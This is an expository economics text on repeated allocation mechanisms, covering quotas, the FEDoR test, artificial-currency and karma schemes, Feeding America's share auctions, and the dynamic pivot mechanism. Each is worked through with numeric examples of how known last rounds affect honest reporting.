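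Quotas spare people from guessing about each other. Suppose two committee members vote left, center or right on many issues, and opposite votes produce a compromise in the center. A member who wants the center and expects the other to vote right would vote left to offset that vote. If each must vote left, center and right equally often, the first member knows the other's overall mix of votes, whatever the other wants, and can vote honestly.

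### Four days and two high claims

Teams usually don't know how much they will value the microscope on a given day until that day. Suppose two teams share it for four days. The values (2 or 10) and the rule for comparing claims are the same as in the original example, but each team must claim 10 on two days and 2 on the other two.

Claiming 10 instead of 2 raises a team's chance of getting the microscope that day by one half, whatever the other team claims. Each team therefore wants to use its two high claims on the days when it values the microscope most. It should use one on a day worth 10, since no later day can be worth more, and wait on a day worth 2, assuming it doesn't discount the value of later days. So each team does best to be honest for as long as the quota allows.

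But a team whose first two days are both worth 10 has used up its high claims and must claim 2 on the last two days. A team whose first two days are both worth 2 must claim 10 on the last two. If the first two days differ, the team has one claim of each kind left, so it can be honest on the third day but must use the remaining claim on the fourth.

| Day | Chance that the quota dictates a team's claim | Chance that the claim is false | Average value obtained |
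|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 6 |

On the fourth day, everybody can work out both claims in advance, so the claims are no more informative than a coin toss. The average over the four days is 7.25, compared with 6 for a lottery and 8 for the first-best. The known end causes only an endgame effect and doesn't make honesty unravel, because a forced claim on day 4 gives nobody a reason to lie on day 1.

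If the teams knew all four values in advance, the quota would still force an average of 0.75 false claims per team, and the average value would still be 7.25. The false claims would be spread over all four days instead of falling on the last two.

Quotas work better when they cover more days. Over K days, a team makes about 0.4√K false claims, or 4 in 100 days and 40 in 10,000. This fits Jackson and Sonnenschein's finding that the share of forced lies is of order 1/√K. Over 100 days, the welfare gap is about 0.16 a day, well above the unavoidable 0.02 loss from a known last round in this example. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined quota for a buyer and a seller who trade many items, under which the loss shrinks exponentially instead. Because they trade all the items at once, they have no last round in which reports become useless.

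When values arrive over time, people must also be patient. On day 3, a team with one high claim left and a value of 2 would use the claim at once if its discount factor were below one third, because tomorrow's value averages 6. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem for this case, the number of rounds must be large enough, and people must be patient enough for that number of rounds. Each person's payoff then comes within any chosen margin of the target in every equilibrium.

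This guarantee covers payoffs but not the decisions themselves. Ball and Kattwinkel's counterexample can be illustrated with a worker whom an employer assigns to one of ten rooms each day. There are ten equally likely kinds of day, numbered 1 to 10, and the employer wants the room number to match the kind of day. The worker prefers lower-numbered rooms on days of kind 1 and doesn't care about the room on other days. A worker who knew the kind of every day in advance would have no reason to lie. But a worker who learns it day by day will report the highest number still available whenever the room doesn't matter, to save the low numbers for days when it does. At least 80% of the room assignments are then wrong, however patient the worker is.

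The worker loses nothing by this, so it doesn't contradict Jackson and Sonnenschein. It also depends on the worker being indifferent. If every reshuffling of reports made the worker strictly worse off, the errors would vanish as patience increased, though possibly very slowly. With only two kinds of claim, as in the microscope example, saving one for later is already the same as reporting honestly.

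### A quota without a last round

A quota of half the days allows two high claims in a four-day game, but it sets no finite limit in an endless one. *Discounted quotas* (Frankel, 2016) instead limits the expected discounted number of times each action may be taken. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the days together have a weight of 10, so a team that may claim 10 half the time can make high claims with a total weight of 5. A high claim uses up 1 of that weight on the first day, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third.

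A discounted quota can still run out. A team whose first six days are all worth 10 uses up almost 4.7 of its quota. It cannot make another high claim until day 12, when a claim uses only 0.31, and after that it has almost nothing left. Although its game never ends, the team is then in much the same position as in the last days of the four-day game. A more patient team reaches this point later, with less of its total payoff at stake.

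If the game instead stops at random and the players don't otherwise discount, the designer can use the chance of continuing as the discount factor. She needs to know how likely the game is to reach each round, but not which round will be the last. In Frankel's model of a principal who delegates repeated choices to an agent, offering the agent a menu of discounted quotas is optimal.

### Testing reports instead of counting them

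Santos, Fernández Anta and López Fernández (2013), in *Quid Pro Quo*, adapted the linking idea to computer networks. Their mechanism assigns tasks everyone wants done but nobody wants to do. Christoforou, Fernández Anta and Santos (2015), in *A Mechanism for Fair Distribution of Resources without Payments*, adapted that mechanism to distribute things people want, such as hospital equipment, bandwidth or advertising slots. They call their version FEDoR (Fair and Efficient Distribution of Resources).

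Each player converts its value into a percentile. If today's value is higher than 80% of the values the player usually has, it reports 0.8. For any continuous distribution of values, honest percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other players therefore know what an honest record looks like without knowing anything about the underlying values, which removes one of the quota's main requirements. But percentiles don't show how much one player values something compared with another. A team whose values range from 1 to 2 has the same claim to the microscope as one whose values range from 1 to 100.

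FEDoR then applies a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether a set of numbers could plausibly have come from a given distribution. The mechanism keeps a player's report if it passes and otherwise replaces it with a random number between 0 and 1. Every player can compute this number from the other players' reports, so no central authority is necessary. The player with the highest number gets the best item, the player with the next highest gets the second best, and so on.

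A player who fails the test still wins each item as often as anyone else on average, but at random times instead of when it values the items most.

### Why a perfect test makes honesty optimal

Suppose nine players compete in every round for three advertising slots with weights of 3, 2 and 1. A player's payoff is the weight of its slot times its own percentile value. Among nine honest players, the highest value averages 0.9, the second highest 0.8 and the third highest 0.7. The total payoff averages 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.7 = 5, or 0.556 per player.

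A player who reports numbers unrelated to its values wins each slot one time in nine, so its slot weight averages 6/9. Its value averages ½ whether it wins or not, so it earns 0.333 a round, 40% less than an honest player. A player whose reports always fail the test earns the same amount.

The proof of truthfulness also has to cover subtler lies. Christoforou and colleagues assume a perfect test, which accepts a report exactly when it is a random draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The mechanism replaces any report that fails, so the number that enters the contest is always such a draw, whatever strategy the player uses. The other eight players face the same competition as before, so each honest player among them still earns 0.556.

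When everyone is honest, the total payoff is also the highest possible, 5. So no player can earn more than 0.556 by lying while the others are honest, because the total would then exceed 5. No player's payoff depends on whether the others are honest, so honesty is optimal whatever they do.

This argument does not depend on the number of rounds. If the test were perfect, it would detect a lie even in a known last round, so it would be safe for players to know when the game ends. But no test can detect a lie from a single report, such as 0.97, because only a long series of reports can look suspicious. A real test therefore has to rely on past reports, and a player can take advantage of that.

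The proof also covers only players who convert values into reports in the same way in every round, so it does not cover a player who is honest for 9,950 rounds and then starts exaggerating. Doncel, de la Pisa and colleagues extend Quid Pro Quo to large groups in *A fair and scalable mechanism for resource allocation*, and they state explicitly that they assume a player's reports do not depend on its own earlier values or on what the others have reported.

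### A real test, and a player who knows the end

Christoforou and colleagues simulated the game with nine players, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check reports. They ran 100 experiments of 10,000 rounds each and applied the test to a history of 1,000 reports, which they filled before play began. For each x between 0 and 1, the test compares the share of a player's reports below x with x itself, then takes the largest difference. They rejected a report if an honest player would produce a difference at least that large less than 10% of the time.

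Honest players earned about 5,400 on average, slightly less than the 5,556 the theory predicts. The test's rejection of some honest reports can explain the shortfall. Each rejection lowers an honest player's earnings by about 0.22, so rejecting a tenth of its reports would lower them by about 220 over the whole game. Even the most successful cheaters earned about 1,500 less than honest players. With a stricter threshold, the test caught about 95% of the cheating instead of 82%, but the share of honest reports it rejected rose to almost 20%.

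Each simulated cheater drew its reports from a fixed distribution for the whole game, including the final rounds. Christoforou and colleagues say that FEDoR suits only games with an infinite or unknown number of rounds, because players who know the number could plan around it. Santos, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2015) also assume an infinite number of rounds in *Fair linking mechanisms for resource allocation with correlated player types*.

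A rough calculation shows how much a player could gain from such a plan. With 1,000 reports and a 10% threshold, the test allows a difference of about 0.0385. Suppose a player's record fits the even distribution perfectly, and the player then reports the maximum, 1, in every round. Each of these reports lowers the share of reports below 1 by a thousandth, so the player can make 38 of them before failing the test. Honest records deviate a little by chance, so a typical player could make about 30.

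A report of 1 practically guarantees the best slot, which is worth 1.5 on average, compared with 0.556 for an honest report. A player that does this in the last 38 rounds gains about 36, or 0.65% of what it would earn honestly over 10,000 rounds. It can gain more by choosing when to lie during the last 1,000 rounds. Lying gains the most when the player's true value is about 0.63, because an honest report would then rarely win much, but the best slot is still valuable. Thirty-eight lies in such rounds would gain about 59, or 1.1%.

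These lies don't make honesty unravel either, because the test uses only a player's own record and the mechanism doesn't need other players to carry out its punishments. A player who expects others to exaggerate at the end has no reason to start earlier. It has a reason to report honestly until then, since lies in the preceding 1,000 rounds would use up the margin.

### Hiding the end gives only approximate honesty

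A player who doesn't know when the game will end can use the same margin in every round. If it adds 0.0385 to each report, up to the maximum of 1, the distribution of its reports stays just within the test's limit, apart from chance variation. It wins the best slot 15% of the time instead of 11%, and its average payoff rises by almost 0.09 a round, or 16%. This is far more than it could gain from a burst of lies at the end.

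That figure is an upper bound, because a player who inflated every report mechanically would often fail the test by bad luck, and would lose more from failing than they gain from a small exaggeration. But players know their own records and the test, so they can see when the next high report would fail and choose a lower one. Ball and Kattwinkel's objection to flexible quotas applies here too, because a test that tolerates small deviations is in effect a flexible quota, and players will move toward the limit of what it allows.

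Even a player who doesn't want to exaggerate may have a reason to lie. Suppose its record contains slightly too few reports below 0.7, and its value today is 0.95. An honest report would fail the test, and the random replacement would win slots with an average weight of 0.67. A report of 0.69 would improve the record, might pass, and would win slots with an average weight of 0.81. Hiding the last round therefore cannot make exact honesty optimal when the test is imperfect.

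The test becomes more precise only slowly as the history grows. The allowed difference is about 1.22/√n for n reports, so a history of 10,000 reports would still allow a difference of 1.2%. The square root comes from chance variation in people's values. Under a quota, this variation forces people to lie when their values happen to differ from the expected mix. A test has to allow for the same variation, so some lies go undetected.

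The two mechanisms have opposite requirements for what people know about the game's length. A director who allows two high claims in four days has to know that there will be four days. If the project ends after two days, a team that saved its claims never gets to use them. She could avoid a long commitment by starting a new quota every four days, but each one would have an uninformative last day. Over 100 days, the average gap would be 0.75 a day, compared with 0.16 under a single 100-day quota.

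FEDoR applies the same test in every round, so the designer never needs to know how long the game will last. According to its designers, the players must not know either, though the calculation suggests that this matters much less in long games. Players who start with a clean history of 1,000 reports and know that they will play 10,000 more rounds can gain about 1% by lying near the end. If they know that they will play only 100 more, the same 38 lies raise a player's total from about 56 to at least 91. A designer who cannot hide the end can keep this gain small by making the game much longer than the test's memory, but players will still exaggerate slightly throughout.

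## Artificial currency and budgets that expire

A quota on high claims is a crude currency, because each high claim a team makes today leaves it one fewer for later. Credits are more flexible, because a team can also choose how much to bid. The director gives each team some credits, auctions the microscope every day and deducts the winning bid from the winner's balance. Credits buy nothing outside the scheme, so a team's only reason to save them is that it might need the microscope more on another day.

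Credits can also work in a single round if there are several goods to bid for. In *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026), buyers divide a budget among several items at once and cannot save any of it, so a credit bid on one item is unavailable for the others. With only one good per round, a credit can be used elsewhere only in later rounds, so it has no other use in a known last round.

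### Two days with three credits each

Suppose two teams share the microscope for two days and start with three credits each. Each team values a day at either 2 or 10, as in the original example, and learns each day's value only on that day. The higher bid wins, the winner pays what it bid, and a coin flip settles ties.

Credits are worthless after the second day, so each team bids all its remaining credits that day. A team with three credits that values the microscope at 2 outbids a team with one credit that values it at 10. Because bids depend only on how many credits each team saved, the winner's average value is 6, the same as in a lottery.

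This blind bidding makes teams bid honestly on the first day. A team that wins the first day with any positive bid will have fewer credits than its rival on the second, so it gives up a day worth 6 on average. Whatever the other team bids on the first day, a team with a value of 10 does best to bid all three credits, and a team with a value of 2 does best to bid nothing. The first day yields 8, the first-best, and the average over the two days is 7.

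In a longer game, blind bidding can start before the last day. If one team spends all its credits on the first of three days, its rival can win the other two by bidding one credit each day, even when the rival's value is only 2.

### A fixed endowment for a fixed number of rounds

*From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2021) gives two general methods for converting a one-round mechanism that uses money into a repeated one that uses credits. The planner estimates how much money each person would spend over the whole game and gives them a similar amount of credits at the start. Under both methods, the gain from untruthful reports and the loss in performance vanish over time.

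A simple case shows why people can gain so little by lying. Two teams share the microscope for 600 days, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The higher report wins, and a team that reports r pays r²/2 credits whether it wins or not. The mechanism in an earlier paper, *Near-efficient allocation using artificial currency in repeated settings*, also charges losers as well as winners. Against an honest rival, a report of r wins with probability r. A team with value v therefore expects to get rv and pay r²/2, and it makes the difference largest by reporting honestly, with r = v. Honest teams pay 1/6 of a credit a day on average, so the director gives each team 100 credits for the 600 days.

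Credits are worthless on day 601, so the teams don't care about the difference between value and payment. Honesty still maximizes that difference every day, so a team that lies can gain at most as much value as the extra credits it spends. An honest team typically finishes with about four credits left over or about four short. If its rival stays honest and solvent, a team with four spare credits can gain at most 4 by lying, or 2% of the 200 it would get from honesty. Over 60,000 days, the typical surplus is about 37 credits and the honest total is 20,000, so the limit on the gain falls to 0.2%.

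With larger endowments, fewer honest teams would run out early, but more would have credits left to spend freely at the end. In *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025), once a person's balance is below the most that a round could cost them, the mechanism treats all their later reports as zero.

### Credits that circulate

In a karma scheme, people earn credits by giving way and spend them by taking their turn. In *To Spend or to Gain*, Berriaud, Elokda and colleagues (2025) name two advantages over a fixed endowment of credits. The scheme can run forever without anyone issuing new credits, and a person who has run out can recover by giving way for a while.

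The smallest karma scheme has a single token. Suppose the microscope is worth 1 or 10 to each of two teams, with equal probability. Each day, the team with the token either uses the microscope and hands over the token, or lets the other team use the microscope and keeps the token. If the holder uses the microscope only when it is worth 10, the teams always achieve the first-best, which averages 7.75 a day.

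Under this plan, each team is equally likely to hold the token tomorrow, so the advantage of holding it today comes entirely from today's use of the microscope. The holder gets a value of 10 half the time, for an expected value of 5. The other team gets an average value of 5.5 half the time, for an expected value of 2.75. The token is therefore worth the difference, 2.25. A holder with a value of 1 could gain 1 by using the microscope now, but would lose 2.25, before discounting, from tomorrow on. Giving way is therefore optimal if the discount factor is at least 1/2.25, or 4/9.

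On a known last day, the holder uses the microscope whatever its value, and the average falls to 5.5. One day earlier, the token is worth 5.5 instead of 2.25, so a holder with a low value is even more willing to wait. On earlier days, it is still worth 2.25. A known last day therefore lowers the teams' total value by 2.25, whether they share the microscope for ten days or ten thousand.

Credits that people earn by working for each other are much more fragile. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) discusses one such scheme, in which parents babysit for one another in exchange for credits. If the parents knew which evening was the last, nobody would babysit that evening, because they could never spend the credit they earned. Credits would then be useless on the last evening, so nobody would babysit the evening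 before to earn one. The same reasoning applies to every earlier evening, so nobody would ever babysit. The microscope scheme avoids this problem because the microscope is available on the last day even if nobody makes an effort.

Elokda and colleagues study karma without a last round, in a large population whose members meet in random pairs, like cars at an intersection. They prove that a stationary equilibrium exists, and in their simulations the right of way goes efficiently to the more urgent user if users care enough about the future. They point out that an earlier road model with a finite horizon had to assume how much karma drivers would keep at the end. If drivers in such a model could choose, they would keep none.

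Returning payments to the bidders also gives them a new reason to lie. In a second-price auction between two people who split each payment equally, the loser's bid sets the price, so the loser receives half a credit more for every credit they add to their bid. Honest bidding is no longer optimal. Berriaud and colleagues propose a bidding rule that adjusts to experience. If everybody follows it, the average gain per round from bidding differently approaches zero as the game gets longer, provided that many auctions run at once and any two people rarely meet in the same one.

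### Food banks that bid shares

Feeding America, a US charity, passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2015) describes how it switched to an artificial currency in 2005, a change that Prendergast helped design. Until then, Feeding America offered food to the food bank whose supplies fell furthest short of its measured need. The food bank could refuse the load, but a refusal counted against it as if it had accepted. A pound of potato chips counted as much as a pound of frozen chicken. Feeding America offered potatoes to the food bank in Idaho when its warehouse was already full of them.

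Charging money would have shown what each food bank wanted, but food banks in the poorest areas may be the least able to raise it. Feeding America instead created a currency called shares, with these rules:

- Food banks receive shares according to need, so those in poorer areas get more.
- Sealed-bid auctions take place twice every weekday, and the highest bidder wins the load.
- Feeding America redistributes shares among the food banks every day, as Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports.
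- Small food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly.
- Prices can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load nobody wants.
- Food banks can sell food from their own donors for shares.

The supply of food in the system rose by about 100 million pounds, to 350 million. Prendergast warns that the increase could have many causes. The first seven months are better evidence because fewer other things had time to change. Supply rose by 50 million pounds in that period, from a base of about 140 million, and 12 million pounds of the food came from food banks selling their own surplus.

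The gain from better matching is harder to measure, because a bid depends on how much a food bank wants the load and on what it expects its shares to buy later. The economist Altmann used a dynamic model of the auctions to separate the two, and estimated that the new system raised welfare by the same amount as 17.1% more food would have under the old one. Neither result shows that food banks bid their true values, and in a first-price auction they have reason to bid less. But the auctions have no announced last day, so a food bank with a full warehouse can save its shares for later.

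### What one bidder can secure alone

Equilibrium results assume that everyone follows their equilibrium strategy. Other research examines what one person can guarantee themselves, whatever the others do. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer (2019), in *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market*, compare this guarantee with the person's ideal utility, which for a single good is the most they could get per round without competition while using the good for no more than their fair share of the rounds. They show that in repeated first-price auctions with credits, each person can secure almost half of their ideal utility in a long game, without knowing anything about the others' preferences.

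*Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos, 2023) extends this to needs that last several rounds, such as a long experiment. For T rounds, the players get T credits in total, split according to their fair shares. Anyone who books more than one round must bid at least 2 credits per round. Without this minimum, someone could block the microscope for weeks with a low bid on a quiet day.

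A player secures half the ideal utility by bidding 2 credits per round whenever they would have used the microscope without competition. The others have fewer than T credits, so they can afford to match that price in at most half of all rounds. The player's own credits also pay for half of their fair share at that price. Over T rounds, the player is guaranteed half the total ideal utility minus a loss of order √T, so the loss per round shrinks like 1/√T. The planner has to know T to issue the right number of credits, but the bidder doesn't need to count the remaining rounds.

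Banerjee and colleagues also prove that no mechanism without money can guarantee everyone more than half. Their proof uses needs that are rare but last many rounds, so better guarantees are possible when every need lasts one round. Csóka proved such a guarantee in September 2026 for the first-price credit auction, in which the winning bid disappears. The benchmark is the fair floor, which is what a person with one nth of the credits would get by sharing the good efficiently with n − 1 copies of themselves.

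The table compares the guarantees per round in two cases, leaving out the losses that vanish in long games.

| | Two people, values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Ten people, each with a value of 1 one day in ten and otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Half the ideal utility | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Fair floor | 0.33 | 0.065 |

With two people, a guarantee of half the ideal utility gives each person less than a coin toss would. The guarantee is much more useful when needs are rare. In both cases, the fair floor is an equal share of the first-best because everyone has the same distribution of values.

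When people differ, the floor that each person can secure alone can be lower than what is achievable, but no allocation rule can give everybody more than 1.283 times their floor. Nobody accepts less than their floor, so the same limit applies to every equilibrium of the auction as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

The guarantee holds even if all the other players collude. The winner of a first-price auction pays their full bid, so a group of rivals can do no more harm than one rival with their combined credits. The player needs to know only their own distribution of values and how many rounds remain. With two equal budgets, evenly spread values and m rounds left, a player with value v bids a fraction 3v/m of their own credits under Csóka's formulas, as long as m is large. For a value of 0.8, this is 2.4% with 100 rounds left and 24% with ten.

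The total loss of order ln T mentioned earlier for evenly spread values also holds for other sufficiently regular values, but for bounded values in general the proof gives only order √T. The constants in the proof are large, so for one of two people with equal budgets and evenly spread values, the proved guarantee is above zero only after about 1,740 rounds. It is within 3% of the floor after 100,000 rounds. Results in actual play may be much better, but the theorem gives little information about a game of 100 rounds.

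### Federal agencies on September 30

A US agency with money left on September 30, the last day of the fiscal year, resembles a team with credits left on the last day. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) model an agency that doesn't know how much it will need later in the year. It saves for emergencies, and if none comes, it spends the savings at year-end on whatever is available.

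Liebman and Mahoney examined 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies spent 8.7% of the year's total in the last week, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told them about calls from the East Coast at 9 p.m. Pacific time on September 30, asking whether he could use some money in the three hours before his own fiscal year ended. Consistent with his account, spending on contracts under $100,000 on the last day was 75% higher in the Pacific time zone.

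The 2013 draft of the study measured quality using the government's ratings of 686 large information technology projects. According to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), the published article found that the odds of a lower rating were at least 2.3 times higher for last-week projects. About 26% of last-week projects received one of the two lowest ratings, compared with 3% of the others.

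A few large failures account for part of the difference. In the draft, when every project counted equally, 10.6% of last-week projects scored below the middle of the scale, compared with 5.7% of the rest. The scores were also judgments by agencies' chief information officers, not measured costs or delays. Those officers might have remembered the rush and marked the projects down, but the gap was similar for officers who had joined the agency recently. If the gap arose because careless offices also spent late, it should have disappeared when Liebman and Mahoney compared projects from the same contracting office, but it did not.

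The Justice Department is allowed to carry unused technology money into later years. Its technology spending did not surge at the end of the year, and its year-end projects were not lower in quality. Liebman and Mahoney caution that the quality finding comes from one agency and a small number of contracts.

In simulations using a model fitted to the spending surge and the quality ratings, rollover would let Congress cut an agency's budget by 13% without reducing what the agency achieves. A one-month grace period would bring 41% of the full gain, and a four-month period would bring 90%. During the grace period, the agency also has its next budget, so it can spend the old money gradually instead of rushing to use it before the new deadline. A designer who issues credits every year could copy this by keeping old credits valid for a few months after the new ones arrive.

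The analogy with credits works for the timing of spending. In both cases, people save because they are unsure of their future needs, and they lose nothing by spending whatever is left at the deadline. But agencies don't bid against each other, so their spending doesn't give goods to the wrong team, as blind bidding for a microscope does. If an agency holds back, nobody else gets the goods, and the unspent money goes back to the Treasury. Agencies also have another reason to spend everything, since Congress may treat a surplus as a sign that they need less next year. The law limits the rush, because agencies generally cannot use this year's money to buy next year's gasoline.

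## Payments in every round, and who enforces them

Credits are worthless after the last round, but money keeps its value, so a team that pays for the microscope with money has a reason to bid honestly on the last day too.

### One auction or a thousand

Suppose the director holds a second-price auction every day. A bidder's values on different days are independent, the rules ignore past bids, and rivals' later bids don't react to what the bidder does today. The bidder's total payoff is then the sum of the daily payoffs, and today's bid affects only today's. Bidding the true value is best for today, as in a single auction, so it is best overall, however many days there are. Honest rivals don't react to past bids, so honest bidding by everyone is an equilibrium.

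With two or more rounds, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose the object is worth 60 to a bidder on both days and a rival bids 50 today. Tomorrow the rival will bid 0 if the bidder bids 0 today, and 100 otherwise. An honest bidder gains 10 today and nothing tomorrow, while one who bids 0 today gains nothing now but 60 tomorrow. Few rivals would behave like this, but a dominant strategy has to be best even against one who does.

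For this reason, designers of repeated mechanisms often settle for making truth a Nash equilibrium. *Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Repeated Stochastic Games* (Satchidanandan and Dahleh, 2022) provides a stronger guarantee for electricity markets that run every day without end. Participants report the probabilities of their possible values at the start, and they are fined if their later reports don't match those probabilities. Honesty is then optimal as long as the other participants avoid strategies that would bankrupt them. But payoffs in this model are long-run averages, and a participant counts as honest even if it lies on a share of days that shrinks to zero, so the result doesn't guarantee honesty on any particular day.

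### When today's bid moves tomorrow's price

*Bring Your Own Objective* (Narang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies data centers where data transfers bid for network links in rapid second-price auctions. The crucial assumption in its theorem is that a bidder's current bid doesn't affect the distribution of any future price. Bidding the true gain from winning now instead of losing now is then a weakly dominant strategy.

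That gain can depend on the number of rounds left. Suppose a transfer is worth 10 if it wins the link once before a deadline, and the price in each round is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. With one round left, the honest bid is 10 and the expected profit is 5. With two rounds left, losing today still leaves that expected profit of 5, so winning today is worth only 5 more and the honest bid is 5. With three rounds left, losing today leaves an expected profit of 6.25, so the honest bid is 3.75. Bidding honestly remains optimal in every round.

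The theorem fails when a bid can change later prices. Suppose a link is available for two rounds and one transfer gains 3 from each round it wins. A rival needs both rounds to finish on time, so it bids 5 in the first and, if it wins, more in the second. If the transfer honestly bids 3 each time, it loses both rounds. If it bids 6 in the first round, it wins but pays 5 for a gain of 3. The rival can no longer finish on time and drops out, so the transfer gets the second round for free and gains another 3. Lying therefore leaves it with a net gain of 1. Overbidding would not help in the last round, because there would be no later price to lower.

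Budgets cause two further problems. First, a bidder with 10 to spend might win an object worth 7 today for 6 and then be unable to afford an object worth 10 that sells for 5 tomorrow. It should therefore bid less than 7 today, even if it can't influence any price. Second, a bidder who expects to lose today may bid above its value so that the winner pays more and has less to spend tomorrow. A seller who sets tomorrow's minimum price after seeing today's bids also violates the assumption.

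Narang and colleagues try to limit such manipulation by showing bidders only a summary of prices across the whole network and charging them only when a transfer is complete. This makes it harder to learn how a bid affects later prices, but the bid still affects them. The theorem's condition is more plausible when there are many short transfers and none affects the overall price much. Narang and colleagues assume that bidders cooperate and do not fully defend against coalitions.

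### Paying for the cost to others, now and later

Rounds are also linked when a decision in one round changes what is possible in later rounds. The pivot mechanism for a single round charges each person an amount equal to the loss their presence causes the others, and the second-price auction is an example. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends this to many rounds by including the loss to others in future rounds.

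Call today's efficient decision x, and call the decision that would be best without a particular person y. Let v be the others' total value today, and let F be the most they could achieve from tomorrow on without that person. Both depend on today's decision. The person pays

p = v(y) − v(x) + δ × [F(y) − F(x)].

Suppose three teams each need the microscope for one day. The experiments are worth 10 to team A, 6 to team B and 4 to team C, the discount factor is 0.9, and the microscope is available for exactly two days. The efficient plan is for A to go today and B tomorrow. Without A, B would go today and C tomorrow. With A, the other teams get 0 instead of 6 today, but 6 instead of 4 tomorrow. A pays their discounted loss, which is 6 + 0.9 × (4 − 6) = 4.2. Tomorrow B pays 4, because it keeps C from using the microscope.

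B could claim a value of 11 to go first. It would then pay 10 + 0.9 × (4 − 10) = 4.6, leaving it with 6 − 4.6 = 1.4. If it is honest, it gets 6 − 4 = 2 tomorrow, which is worth 1.8 today.

The number of days again affects how much A pays, but not whether A should report honestly. If today were the only day, A would pay 6. With three or more days, A would pay 0.96, because A would delay each of the others by only a day.

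Honesty is optimal because each person's payoff from today on equals the total value with them minus the total value without them. For A this is 15.4 − 9.6 = 5.8, the same as 10 − 4.2. A's report can't change the total without A, and the total with A is highest when the planner knows the truth. Honesty is therefore optimal whatever the others' current values are, provided they report honestly. Information that arrives later may still make somebody wish they had reported differently.

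The mechanism also works when people learn their values over time. Suppose one team knows that the microscope is worth 5 a day to it, while a new team thinks it is worth either 0 or 8 a day, with equal chances, and can find out only by using it. With two days and no discounting, the new team should go first, although its expected value is only 4 a day. If the value turns out to be 8, it keeps the microscope for the second day, and otherwise the other team gets it. This yields 10.5 on average, compared with 10 if the other team has the microscope on both days. The new team pays 5 for each day it uses the microscope. It expects to lose 1 on the first day, but has an even chance of gaining 3 on the second. With only one day, the new team could not use what it learned, so the microscope should go to the other team.

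Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, nobody ever gains by leaving, however impatient they are. The planner doesn't have to commit to future decisions, because the efficient plan is still efficient in each new round. People stop paying once they can no longer affect any decision. Bergemann and Välimäki prove that, if preferences are sufficiently varied, no other efficient mechanism has this property while keeping people honest and willing to take part. The property is useful when payments are hard to collect. If A could pay its 4.2 next month, its incentives today would be the same in theory, but by then it would have finished its experiment and have no reason to pay.

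### Keeping the money in the group

In the pivot mechanism, people make their payments to the planner. Returning the money carelessly can give them a new reason to lie, as with credits that bidders share. Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, show how to keep all the money within the group.

They build on a one-round mechanism that Kenneth Arrow and, separately, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published in 1979. Suppose two teams have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the team with the higher report wins. A team that reports r pays r²/2, as in the 600-day credit scheme, but the payment goes to the other team. This is the average value that an honest rival loses because of the report. If the reports are 0.8 and 0.5, the first team pays 0.32 and receives 0.125. A team's report doesn't affect the payment it receives, so honesty is still optimal.

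In a game with several rounds, one person's report today might affect how much another receives later. Athey and Segal remove this influence by basing each payment on how much a person's new report changes the others' expected total payoff, now and in the future. The others pay the person that amount in equal shares, or receive it in equal shares if it is negative. As long as the person is honest, these changes average zero whatever anyone else has reported, so nobody else can expect to profit by influencing them.

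This requires that one person's private information not help predict another's. Otherwise, a person might be able to predict the likely direction of someone else's surprise.

### When nobody enforces the payments

A court or a director can collect a payment in the last round as easily as in the first. Without an outside enforcer, people pay only if they prefer paying to walking away, so the number of rounds matters again.

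Suppose the two teams own the microscope jointly and use the 1979 mechanism every day. The largest net payment is ½, which a team owes if its value is 1 and the other's is 0. If a team refuses to pay, they toss a coin for the microscope every day from then on. A team averages ⅓ a day under the mechanism and ¼ under the coin toss, so refusing costs it 1/12 on every later day. Paying is worthwhile if

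½ ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 1/12,

or δ ≥ 6/7, about 0.86.

On a known last day, the winner has no reason to pay, so the teams go back to tossing a coin. Because they will do so whatever happened before, the winner has no reason to pay on the previous day either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first.

But if a director controls access to the microscope, she can exclude a team that refused to pay. A team excluded from two days of coin tosses loses ½, which is enough to enforce even the largest payment if the teams don't discount future payoffs. The teams can therefore use the efficient mechanism until two days are left, and toss a coin on each of those days.

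Athey and Segal show that their mechanism can work without an outside enforcer in an endless game if people are patient enough. According to Bergemann and Välimäki, the result also requires conditions on how people's circumstances change over time. For example, a team that expected never to need the microscope again would have no reason to keep paying, however patient it was.

### A buyer and a seller who keep meeting

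In *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*, Athey and Miller (2007) study a seller who has a new perishable good in every round and a buyer who may value it more. Each trader knows only their own value, and new values arise independently in every round. Athey and Miller require honesty to be optimal whatever the other trader's current value is, so spying on the other trader doesn't help.

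Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the buyer's value is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.9. Neither can improve their price by lying, but a bank has to supply the 0.6 difference. The bank's average cost is 1/6 a round, so it charges each trader a fee of 1/12 in every round, including rounds without a trade.

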